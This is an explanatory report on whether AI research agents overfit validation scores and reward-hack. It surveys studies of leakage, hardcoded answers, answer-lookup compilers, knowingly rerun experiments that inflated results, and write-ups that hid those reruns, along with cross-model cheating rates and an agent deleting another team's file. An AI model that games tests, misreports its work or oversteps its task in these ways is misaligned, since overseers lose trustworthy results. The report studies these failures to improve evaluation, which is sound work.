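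Overtuning occurs only when noise makes the search give up a better option. An inflated score alone is not overtuning, since a winner can score too high and still be the best choice available.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 30% lost more than a tenth of the possible improvement, and 10% ended with settings worse than the default. These figures exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which the search never noticeably improved on the default. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% ended with settings worse than the default.

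The amount of data explains part of the difference. In a collection of datasets with 500 to 5,000 examples each, overtuning was rarer and milder on the larger ones. It was also rarer when the search averaged each score over several splits of the data. It was more common with flexible models and in longer searches, although the effect of search length leveled off.

The evidence is mixed on whether more sophisticated search methods overfit more. *Bayesian optimization* uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next. Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimization than with random search, but less severe. They also cite work by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which validation scores overstated test performance by more under Bayesian optimization than under random search, but the settings it found did slightly better on the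 test.

Early work in *neural architecture search*, the branch of AutoML that designs networks, shows that a search can also be wasted on methods that do little better than random selection. Li and Talwalkar argued in 2019 that random search was competitive with the elaborate methods of the time. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for DARTS, a well-known search method, on CIFAR-10. The 20 networks that DARTS scored highest had an average accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 96.8% for 20 picked at random from those it had evaluated. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the range of designs that people had given the program to search. The final ranking added almost nothing, although the random picks were still networks that DARTS had chosen to evaluate.

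### Would the same protections hold for a machine?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why overfitting has been so mild. One is that successful recipes are simple enough to describe in a few words. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested this idea on AI agents. The other reasons come from studies of human practice, and some would hold better than others if the searcher were fast and tireless.

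Mania and colleagues attribute much of the protection against overfitting to similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Chance therefore tends to raise or lower similar models' scores together, so it affects the difference between them less. If two models differ in correctness on a fraction d of n questions, chance typically shifts that difference by about √(d/n). On ImageNet's 50,000 images, that is 0.17 percentage points for the actual pairs and 0.28 for pairs with independent errors.

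This protection should largely survive automation. The networks in the DARTS search agreed on more than 97% of images, and an agent that makes small edits to a single training script will probably also produce similar models. The protection would weaken if agents explored very different designs. It also does little to help distinguish small real gains from lucky ones, because two models that agree on 97% of questions can differ by at most three points in accuracy.

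Having many possible answers to each question is a less dependable protection against overfitting. In their best attack on ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues got around it by narrowing uncertain images to a few likely categories. With only two categories left, labeling an image is close to answering a yes-or-no question. Allouah and Duchi's attack on language-model benchmarks was similar, because each entry used one of two existing models for every question. A capable agent can easily draw up such shortlists.

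Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would mount such an attack by accident, but they note that it combines candidates in much the same way as boosting, a standard technique for merging weak models into a strong one. An agent that merges its candidates and weights them by validation score would carry out much of the attack without intending to cheat.

The explanation most at risk concerns memory. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied analysts who gradually forget. In their model, the influence of past results shrinks by a factor λ at each step, so λ = 0 means no memory and λ = 1 means perfect memory. They proved that a suitable scoring procedure can keep the error for such an analyst at roughly √(K/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where

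K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

K acts as the number of past rounds that still matter, however long the analyst works. It is about 22 when λ is 0.9, about 460 when λ is 0.99, and about 6,900 when λ is 0.999. The protection disappears as memory becomes perfect. Zrnic and Hardt proved a similar result for analysts who stick to their first impressions, giving less and less weight to new results.

These theorems are about idealized analysts, and Zrnic and Hardt did not measure how much real researchers forget. But the theorems' assumptions suit people better than agents. Zrnic and Hardt note that people usually pay attention only to the first few digits of a result. An agent, by contrast, can reread a complete log of exact scores before every experiment. Some automated methods do forget in the required way, including some standard optimization algorithms. A loop that clears the agent's memory after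 each trial and passes on only the current best script would also make the agent forget.

The difference in memory between agents and human competitors matters more because agents are faster. A hundred agents, each running 12 experiments an hour as autoresearch does, would take about 29 hours to match the 35,247 submissions to Kaggle's largest accuracy competition. They could write every score to one shared log, whereas each Kaggle competitor knew only a small part of the results.

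## Do AI research agents overfit their validation scores?

Despite their speed and memory, AI agents have overfitted little when an outside program scored their work against answers they could not see. They do worse when they write their own validation tests, often because the tests contain mistakes. When researchers gave agents the validation answers and told them to raise the score by any means, the agents trained on the answers.

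### The validation gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. In each one, the agent trains a model and submits predictions for a test set whose answers it never sees. The agent needs a validation score to choose among its candidate solutions, and many agents compute this score themselves from part of the training data. A common measure of success is the medal rate, the share of runs that would have earned at least a bronze medal in the original competition.

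Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured how much better an agent could do with a perfect choice of final entry. When they picked the entry by its test score instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). That gap is large given that their agent, AIRA-dojo, won medals in only 26% of its runs in a later comparison on 30 of the competitions.

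Part of the gap comes from luck rather than overfitting, because picking by test score favors models that happened to do well on the test questions. If an agent has twenty equally good models, one will do best on the test by chance, and its score may be high enough to cross a medal threshold. Even a perfectly accurate validation score could not identify that model in advance.

The rest of the gap has several possible causes. Agents that report their own scores can game them. Agents also use the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the winner. Some draw a new random split for each candidate, so a weak model can win on an easy split. The scoring code may also have bugs, or the program that reads its output may pick up the wrong number.

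### A fixed split with hidden answers

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an agent called AIRA2 partly to find out which of these causes matters. Eight copies of a language model work in parallel, each with its own GPU, and modify solutions from a shared pool. A procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation scores the solutions:

1. Before the search starts, a program splits the labeled data at random into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a selection set (10%). The split stays the same for every candidate and every run.
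2. The agents see the answers only for the training set. When an agent submits a candidate, a separate program scores it on the search set and returns the score alone.
3. When time runs out, the program picks the final entry by its score on the selection set, which has played no part in the search.

To test the procedure, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 without it, letting the agents choose their own splits and report their own scores. The results below are average percentile ranks on the 30 competitions, where 100 means first place on the Kaggle leaderboard.

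| Search time | Hidden Consistent Evaluation | Agents score themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

These figures imply a benefit of 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the text of *AIRA2* gives 13.0 and 18.4. Either way, the benefit is large, and it came despite training on a fifth less data. Without the procedure, two more days of searching brought no improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe this as a decline, but the half-point drop is well within the margin of error, so "plateau" fits better.

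Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the self-scoring agents' stall to noisy evaluation rather than memorized validation data. They looked for signs of memorization under the fixed split. If the search had overfitted the search set, picking the final entry by that set should have given worse test results as the search went on, and picking by the untouched selection set should have done clearly better. Instead, test results kept improving under both methods, and the difference between them was marginal.

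A fixed split makes comparisons between similar models less noisy because, as with the ImageNet classifiers, chance raises or lowers their scores together. If two models are each 90% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 5% of questions, testing both on the same 1,000 questions instead of separate sets of 1,000 cuts the typical chance difference between their scores from 1.3 points to 0.7.

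But *AIRA2* also counts mistakes as "noise". In some runs, a bug in the agent's scoring code produced a perfect validation score on any split of the data. Averaging over more splits would not have exposed the bug, and those runs made no further progress because no later candidate could beat a perfect score. Hidden Consistent Evaluation removed lucky splits, scoring bugs and gamed scores at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

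Even with the procedure, AIRA2 finished about four percentile points below what it would have achieved by choosing solutions by their test scores, and some of that gap comes from the luck described above. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out real overfitting in the future, when agents have more computing power.

High scores on MLE-bench can also be misleading if agents find existing solutions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that agents with web search, or with a library of advice from Kaggle, may be able to look up winning solutions to the competition they are attempting. Splitting the data differently can't fix this, because those solutions would raise both the validation and test scores, and the gap between the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

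### Summaries of 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested for overfitting differently in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They reasoned that a good training recipe is easy to describe to an expert, while a model that exploits the quirks of thousands of particular examples is hard to describe. If a short summary of an agent's work lets someone else match its score without seeing the validation set, the score probably didn't depend on those quirks. The description-length bound formalizes this argument, using the fact that few models have short descriptions.

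The experiment used three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, edited a training script for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score after each. Its neutral instructions were to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. Each time it set a new record, a second agent read its logs and wrote a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A third agent, the reproducer, then had to build the model using only the summary and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation set. Its instructions told it not to search for better settings.

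The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing images and training a small language model. Seven validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth had five million tokens of text. The explorers set 41 records, and reproducers with 32-token summaries matched 38 of them. They failed to match two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model.

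The reproducer needed the information in the summaries to do well. When Bertran, Roth and Wu gave it a blank summary on six tasks, it did only about as well as the explorer had in its first round. They also gradually shortened the summary of one language model. The explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, yet a 16-token summary was enough for the reproducer to match its result. At eight tokens, the summary no longer included details such as the batch size, and performance collapsed.

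However, a "match" means a score within 5% of the explorer's. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a reproducer with 90% would pass, even though it made two-thirds more errors. The test can therefore rule out large false gains but not the small ones that build up late in a search.

The formal guarantee is also loose. With 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of nearly 20 points. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge this and treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity. They add that the bound covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's model is sound too, but doesn't prove it.

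### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten its previous best. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also reveals the size of a clear improvement. Over three runs per task, agents did as well on held-out data as they had with exact scores, or slightly better, in all eight tasks. This suggests that their success didn't depend on seeing the exact scores.

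Bertran, Roth and Wu conclude that most of the useful information in a validation score is coarse. Their agents were usually choosing between quite different approaches, and the gap in scores was large enough that its exact size didn't matter.

One-bit feedback also allows a much tighter guarantee. Each run was limited to 50 trials and seven improvements, so the seventh improvement has about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 examples, the description-length bound gives the model from that improvement a margin of 4.7 points. A more precise formula for models with few errors cuts this to about 2.5 points for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy. In the five classification tasks, the actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from zero to 1.9 points.

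The most direct evidence is that the explorers' results on validation data and on held-out data from the same source rose together on all eight tasks, even when the explorers saw exact scores. This evidence doesn't depend on compression.

The main weakness Bertran, Roth and Wu identify is that the language model may have seen some of the validation data before the experiment began. Most of the datasets are public, and neither method restricts an agent's use of data it has already memorized. They give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The explorers needed many rounds to reach their best models, and the reproducers failed when the summaries became too short. A firmer answer would require datasets collected after the model's training ended.

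### When agents can read the validation answers

Bertran, Roth and Wu then tried to make the same agents overfit. They put the validation examples and their answers in the explorer's workspace, and told it that its sole objective was to maximize validation accuracy and that earlier agents had achieved very strong results. For five of the eight tasks, they also used smaller validation sets. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 set from 5,000 images to 200, and a tenth of its labels were wrong.

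On every task, the agents found that training on the validation data was the best strategy. Some fine-tuned their finished model on it, while others mixed it into the training set. Of 102 records, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the held-out score.

These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a 128-token summary, because the agent had no validation data to train on. Bertran, Roth and Wu flagged a record as overfitted when its reproduction failed. This test caught all 38 overfitted records and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

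The method's flags would be less reliable where overfitting is rare. If 50 of 1,000 records were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch all 50 but also flag about 89 sound ones. The overfitting it caught was also easy to detect, since training on the answers leaves a much bigger gap than picking a candidate that scored well by luck. Bertran, Roth and Wu say they did not try to model subtler kinds of overuse.

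### Leakage in agents' own tests

An agent can gain access to validation answers without permission. *Data leakage* occurs when a model benefits from information it would not have on new cases. Agents that design their own experiments often cause it by mistake.

*AdaPRA* (2026) describes several mistakes by data-science agents. One agent had to predict laboratory earthquakes from a continuous seismic signal, and it split the recording into training and validation pieces at random. The training set therefore included data from moments before and after each validation piece, which made the task far easier than predicting the future. The same agent presented a model's predictions on its training data as predictions on new data. In a chemistry task, another agent predicted a quantity from measurements that were components of that quantity.

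Leakage has also appeared inside a research loop. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) searched for features of a program's code that predict the program's performance. One of its early proposals used the average score of each subgroup in the training data instead of the code, which gave a deceptively good fit. Another used the search round that produced each program. Later programs scored higher because they descended from better ones, so the round number predicted the score without identifying what made a design good. The researchers hid the round numbers from the loop and banned features based on average scores.

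Some kinds of leakage inflate scores much more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds on eight datasets, pairing each leaky model with a clean one trained on the same split. The largest and most consistent false gains came from leaks that used the answers or reused the held-out examples. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome among the people in it. If the calculation includes the test cases, a postcode with only one person in it is replaced by that person's answer. Even categories with no predictive value produced a false gain, which was larger when each category had fewer examples.

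A flawed method can make a result unreliable without raising the score. *Beyond Execution* (2026) found at least one methodological fault in 17 of 30 attempts by agents to reproduce scientific experiments. Many of the faults arose because the agent ran out of memory or time, so it stopped the experiment early, or trained for fewer rounds than the original study without saying so in its report.

Other faults do make results look better. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects. It found that they looked at test data during training and picked easier benchmarks over more representative ones.

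### Narrowing proposals

Even when the scoring is sound, a loop can become less useful if the agent keeps proposing the same kind of change. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran loops modeled on autoresearch for hundreds of rounds on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving its school mathematics, and rewriting its prompts.

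The agent kept changing different lines of code, but when He and colleagues grouped the edits by purpose, the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70% over 500 rounds. They also sorted edits into nine categories, such as changes to the optimizer, and measured how evenly the agent used them. In the instruction task, variety fell over 300 rounds from the equivalent of about six equally common categories to about three. Making the model's output more random barely helped.

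To see whether the gains were real, He and colleagues tested the improved systems on benchmarks that the loop had never used. For the mathematics loop, which worked to its score on GSM8K, these were a science quiz and a set of harder mathematics problems. Only 38% to 49% of the measured gains appeared on the other benchmarks. As a control, He and colleagues ran a loop that drew its edits at random from a pool the language model had written at the start. Multiplying each measured gain by the share that carried over gives these approximate results after 300 rounds:

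| Task | Agent, loop's score | Agent, other tests | Random edits, loop's score | Random edits, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (drop in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| School mathematics (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Rewriting prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The agent did about twice as well as random edits on the loop's own score, but only slightly better than them on the other tests. Most of what it gained by learning from earlier results was therefore specific to the benchmark it was working on.

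That doesn't make it false. Scores on different benchmarks are not in the same units, and a ten-point gain on GSM8K need not bring a ten-point gain on a science quiz, so the percentages are not direct estimates of p. He et al. also report that the gap between the two kinds of gain widened throughout the run, but the gap would widen even if a constant 40% of each gain carried over. The comparison with random edits is more informative, because it applies the same tests to both loops.

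Narrowing seems to cause part of the problem. When He and colleagues made the loop favor neglected categories and reject edits that resembled recent ones, the share of the gain that carried over to benchmarks the loop never used rose from 44% to 71% on average. But a different remedy worked almost as well without restoring much variety. Every ten rounds, a program checked a second set of benchmarks and undid recent changes if the gap between the two scores had grown too large, which raised the share to 67%. With both remedies, the share was 79%, and it was still 74% on a further set of benchmarks that neither the loop nor the check had used. The loop's own score fell by less than 2%.

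*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes similar behavior in one long run. The agent kept building on its current best design and became more cautious after failures. The paper suggests reserving some experiments for untried ideas, however unlikely they seem. Working on many solutions at once may also help. With the same total compute, AIRA2 did better on eight GPUs than on one, and the gap grew from 3.1 percentile points at 24 GPU-hours to 7.5 at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the wider search kept it from getting stuck on one approach.

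### Why the results differ

The experiments of Bertran, Roth and Wu and those of He and colleagues both included a loop that trained a small language model in runs of a few minutes, but they checked each loop's gains on different kinds of text. Bertran, Roth and Wu used held-out text from the same collection, which tests for selection on noise, and found that the gains were real. He and colleagues used other kinds of text, which also tests for transfer failure, and found that 41% of the gains carried over. Both results could be true of the same loop, because a recipe can be truly better for one collection of text and only slightly better for others.

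Differences in who has access to the answers explain much of the remaining disagreement. Bertran, Roth and Wu found that a model behaved well when it could see only scores, but the same model trained on the validation set when it had the data and was told to exploit it. AIRA2 improved when its agents no longer controlled the scoring. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes further and divides the work among three agents. One improves the model, a second scores it on a test set that the first can't reach, and a third checks the record of each run for signs of cheating. The researchers adopted these rules after agents took shortcuts in a trial with ordinary research code.

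Leakage can occur even when the answers are hidden. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict which patients will develop an infection, and the records include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the infection began. A random split puts that column in the training, validation and test sets, so the model does well on all three but fails on newly admitted patients, who don't have those prescriptions yet. *LeakBench* (2026), an audit for agents that build medical prediction models, checks separately whether the agent kept its datasets apart and whether each variable would have been available when the prediction was made. It treats failing the second check as fatal. Clinical experts have not yet validated its rules.

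Noise in the validation score can also inflate the reported gain. The instruction loop in He et al. used a validation set of 500 examples and reported a gain of 8.9 points. If 300 unrelated candidates were all equally good, each with an even chance of winning any comparison, the rule for the best of k gives a false gain of up to 7.6 points. Real candidates resemble one another, so luck probably explains much less than that, but only a test on fresh examples of the same kind could show how much. With 5,000 examples, the smallest number in Bertran, Roth and Wu's main experiments, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 points.

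A longer search increases this kind of luck only slightly, but the real gains left to find late in a search may be smaller than the noise. An agent that is still finding improvements of several points can ignore the noise, and one bit of feedback is enough to guide it. Bertran, Roth and Wu's one-bit runs stopped after at most 50 trials, which would take about four hours at autoresearch's pace.

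## How often do agents raise a score without improving anything?

On two benchmarks where AI agents optimized code over 100 steps, 74% and 47% of attempts raised the score the agents could see without improving the result on a more demanding hidden test. Many of those false gains probably involved no cheating. Measured rates of cheating alone range from under 1% of runs to more than 60%, depending on the model.

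### Faster kernels without faster training

The two figures, 73.8% and 46.8% before rounding, come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which the company Weco AI presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints that study in full and extends it to larger programs.

The higher figure is for Kernel-Bench, a set of 43 tasks in which an agent tries to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation of a neural network. The agent was scored on how fast the kernel ran on its own, but the target was the speed of training a whole model with it. Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as reward hacking if the new kernel beat the original on its own but training with it was no faster or failed.

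The lower figure is for ten problems from ALE-Bench, which ask for a program that finds good solutions to puzzles such as scheduling deliveries or packing boxes. Here the agent's score came from a limited set of example cases, and the target was the program's result on the full hidden set.

Three models from late 2025 made three attempts at each task. Without any countermeasure, they had these rates of false gains:

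| Model | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 33% |

With only ten problems, the ALE-Bench rates are too uncertain to rank the models.

Zhao and colleagues' definition covers every kind of proxy overfitting, not only exploiting a flaw in the score. For example, a kernel that doubles the speed of an operation taking up 2% of training time saves only 1%, which ordinary variation in timing can hide. The agent has done what the task asked, but the gain has failed to transfer. A kernel that works only for the input sizes in the test, however, is a reward hack in the narrow sense. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many false gains were of each type. On ALE-Bench, they describe the problem simply as overfitting to the visible cases.

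Some of the false gains were substantial. On Kernel-Bench, the measured improvement exceeded the real one by an average of 70% to 96% of the original performance, depending on the model. GPT-5.1-Codex had false gains least often but had the largest average gap.

### Longer runs

The reported rate of reward hacking on Kernel-Bench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues describe these figures as the difference between two success rates, which may be why 57.8% is below the overall figure of 73.8%.

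They suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early, after which the search increasingly selects changes that help only the score. That is plausible, but the rise in false gains alone doesn't prove it, because more attempts produce gains of any kind as the run goes on. Suppose 35% of attempts have beaten the original kernel after 10 steps and 77% after 100, and three-quarters of the gains are false at both points. The share of all attempts with a false gain would then rise from 26% to 58%, even though gains were no less reliable at 100 steps than at 10.

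The practical result is similar either way for someone running a loop. Between step 10 and step 100, the number of kernels that looked better grew much faster than the number that sped up training.

### Asking agents to check themselves

The study also tested a remedy called *retrospection*. The model periodically reviewed the whole search, including the code changes and their scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included a warning. The scoring method stayed the same, and the agent got no new tests.

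Zhao and colleagues tried triggering the review at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and also after every new best score. These are the rates of false gains, averaged over the three models:

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
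| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings reduced false gains on Kernel-Bench by 17 to 19 points. Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, for no obvious reason. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since each Kernel-Bench figure is based on 387 attempts. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that the remedy is sensitive to how it is triggered. The setting that worked best on Kernel-Bench had the worst result on ALE-Bench.

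The difference may arise because a model can sometimes recognize a kernel built around the test by reading the code. A scheduling program that happens to suit the visible cases may look just like one that works in general, so only testing on more cases would help tell them apart.

### Programs that pass every visible test

*SpecBench* measures the problem in larger software projects. Agents built 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting, filtering and joining tables one at a time, and a hidden test would do all three in one query.

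Every model got nearly full marks on the visible tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests with all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues used, including one modeled on autoresearch. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but none closed the gap completely.

Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs to find out why. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the features worked individually but didn't share the information they needed to work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is reward hacking only loosely, since the agent had built an incomplete program and the visible tests didn't cover what was missing.

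In the worst case, the search loop discarded real progress in favor of a deliberate exploit. An agent was building a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Early in the search, it wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because its score was higher.

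Severe gaps were more common in larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had large gaps. More search steps did not reliably reduce the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help when an agent can do the work but hasn't had the feedback it needs. When the work is too hard for the agent, they think the extra tests give it more to pass one by one.

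Human supervision doesn't remove such blind spots either. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier built a C compiler under continuous supervision, aiming to pass a standard suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of them but only 83% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in the process had rewarded rejecting invalid ones.

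### Two agents with the same instructions

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared two coding agents on a real problem from an app for people memorizing the Quran. A program had to identify the verses in an automatic transcript of a recitation and split the text between them. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, both followed the autoresearch pattern, with three runs each of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

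The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But all three Codex programs contained hardcoded answers. The agent had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into the code of each program, many of them to fix errors on particular recordings. The Claude Code programs contained no hardcoded answers.

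Both agents had found much the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for the remaining errors. At that point Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its final lead by continuing. The instructions didn't rule out memorizing answers, and the setup made it easy because the loop had no held-out test and its error reports printed the correct verses.

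Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed four things at once. They held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told the agents about the held-out test, and isolated each run from the others. The hardcoding disappeared in three new runs per agent. The experiment can't show which change was responsible, although the first two made memorization both harder and useless.

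Codex still tuned its programs closely to the visible recordings, and this had little effect on the held-out ones. Leaving aside errors on recordings that weren't recitations at all, the three runs compare as follows:

| Codex run | Experiments | Error, visible recordings | Error, held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Second | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Third | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

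The longer runs included more than twice as many experiments as the second run, and their reported error was less than a fifth as large, but they performed about as well as the second run on new recordings. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe the extra tuning as wasted effort that did no harm.

Codex's programs transferred better than Claude Code's on this measure, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Codex's only serious failure was to classify one held-out recording as a recitation when it wasn't. The test had only two non-recitation recordings, so that one mistake added 0.5 to the run's total score.

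Three runs per agent on a single task are too few to establish a lasting difference between the two products. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tested agents on a benchmark where they could easily hardcode answers or edit the tests, found explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code.

### Cheating rates by model

The AI security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026, when it launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came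 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These rates don't measure how often agents produce false gains in research. Gray Swan counts tampering with a score, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was using. An agent might delete such a file but never tamper with a scoring script, or the reverse.

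AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the language model that checked the logs may have missed some cases.

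Cheating rates for three Google models range from 8% to 63% on the same scenarios, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that how much a model cheats depends on its training, including its alignment training, as well as its capability. Self-improvement does not necessarily increase cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking on kernel tasks declined over successive agents, although the loop that produced them had not selected for honesty.

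None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, since the models also differ in size and ability. A low rate on a company's known test scenarios also may not carry over to a long research project, where the agent has more chances to cheat and a stronger incentive to do so.

### Fishing for lucky results in a research project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, which tests AI models on a complete research project. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and write up the results, without internet access.

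Their methods had to beat a strong existing baseline. Owen and Bye compared the gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol appears to have copied it from earlier work. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

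Both models reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. In the transcripts, both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores but went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

This is selection on noise done knowingly, so the usual distinction between bad luck and reward hacking does not apply. Owen and Bye call it likely reward hacking but leave open how far it reflects an intention to cheat, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, rerunning the final method would remove the false gain.

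A reader of the models' write-ups might not have known about the reruns. Fable 5's write-up mentioned them in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or were not new. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which they say reduces the value of using AI for such research.

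Newer models did better but still didn't match the original paper. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So part of the difficulty was in implementing a good idea once the model had it.

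The comparison with SDPO sets a high bar because SDPO is a published success, and many human projects with the same budget would also have produced nothing as good. Results from a single research problem can't show how often agents inflate their results in general, although both of the models that Owen and Bye tested without prior knowledge of the answer did so.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

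### Rare cheating in a long loop

Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a research loop, because the loop discards most honest attempts and keeps whatever scores well. If each experiment had a 0.8% chance of producing a cheat that raises the score, 700 experiments would produce between five and six cheats on average. That rate is the lowest of those above, although Gray Swan measured it on quite different tasks. Karpathy's agent found only 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. If a similar loop found 20 real improvements and also accepted every cheat, more than a fifth of the accepted changes would be cheats. At a rate of 8%, cheats would outnumber real improvements by almost three to one.

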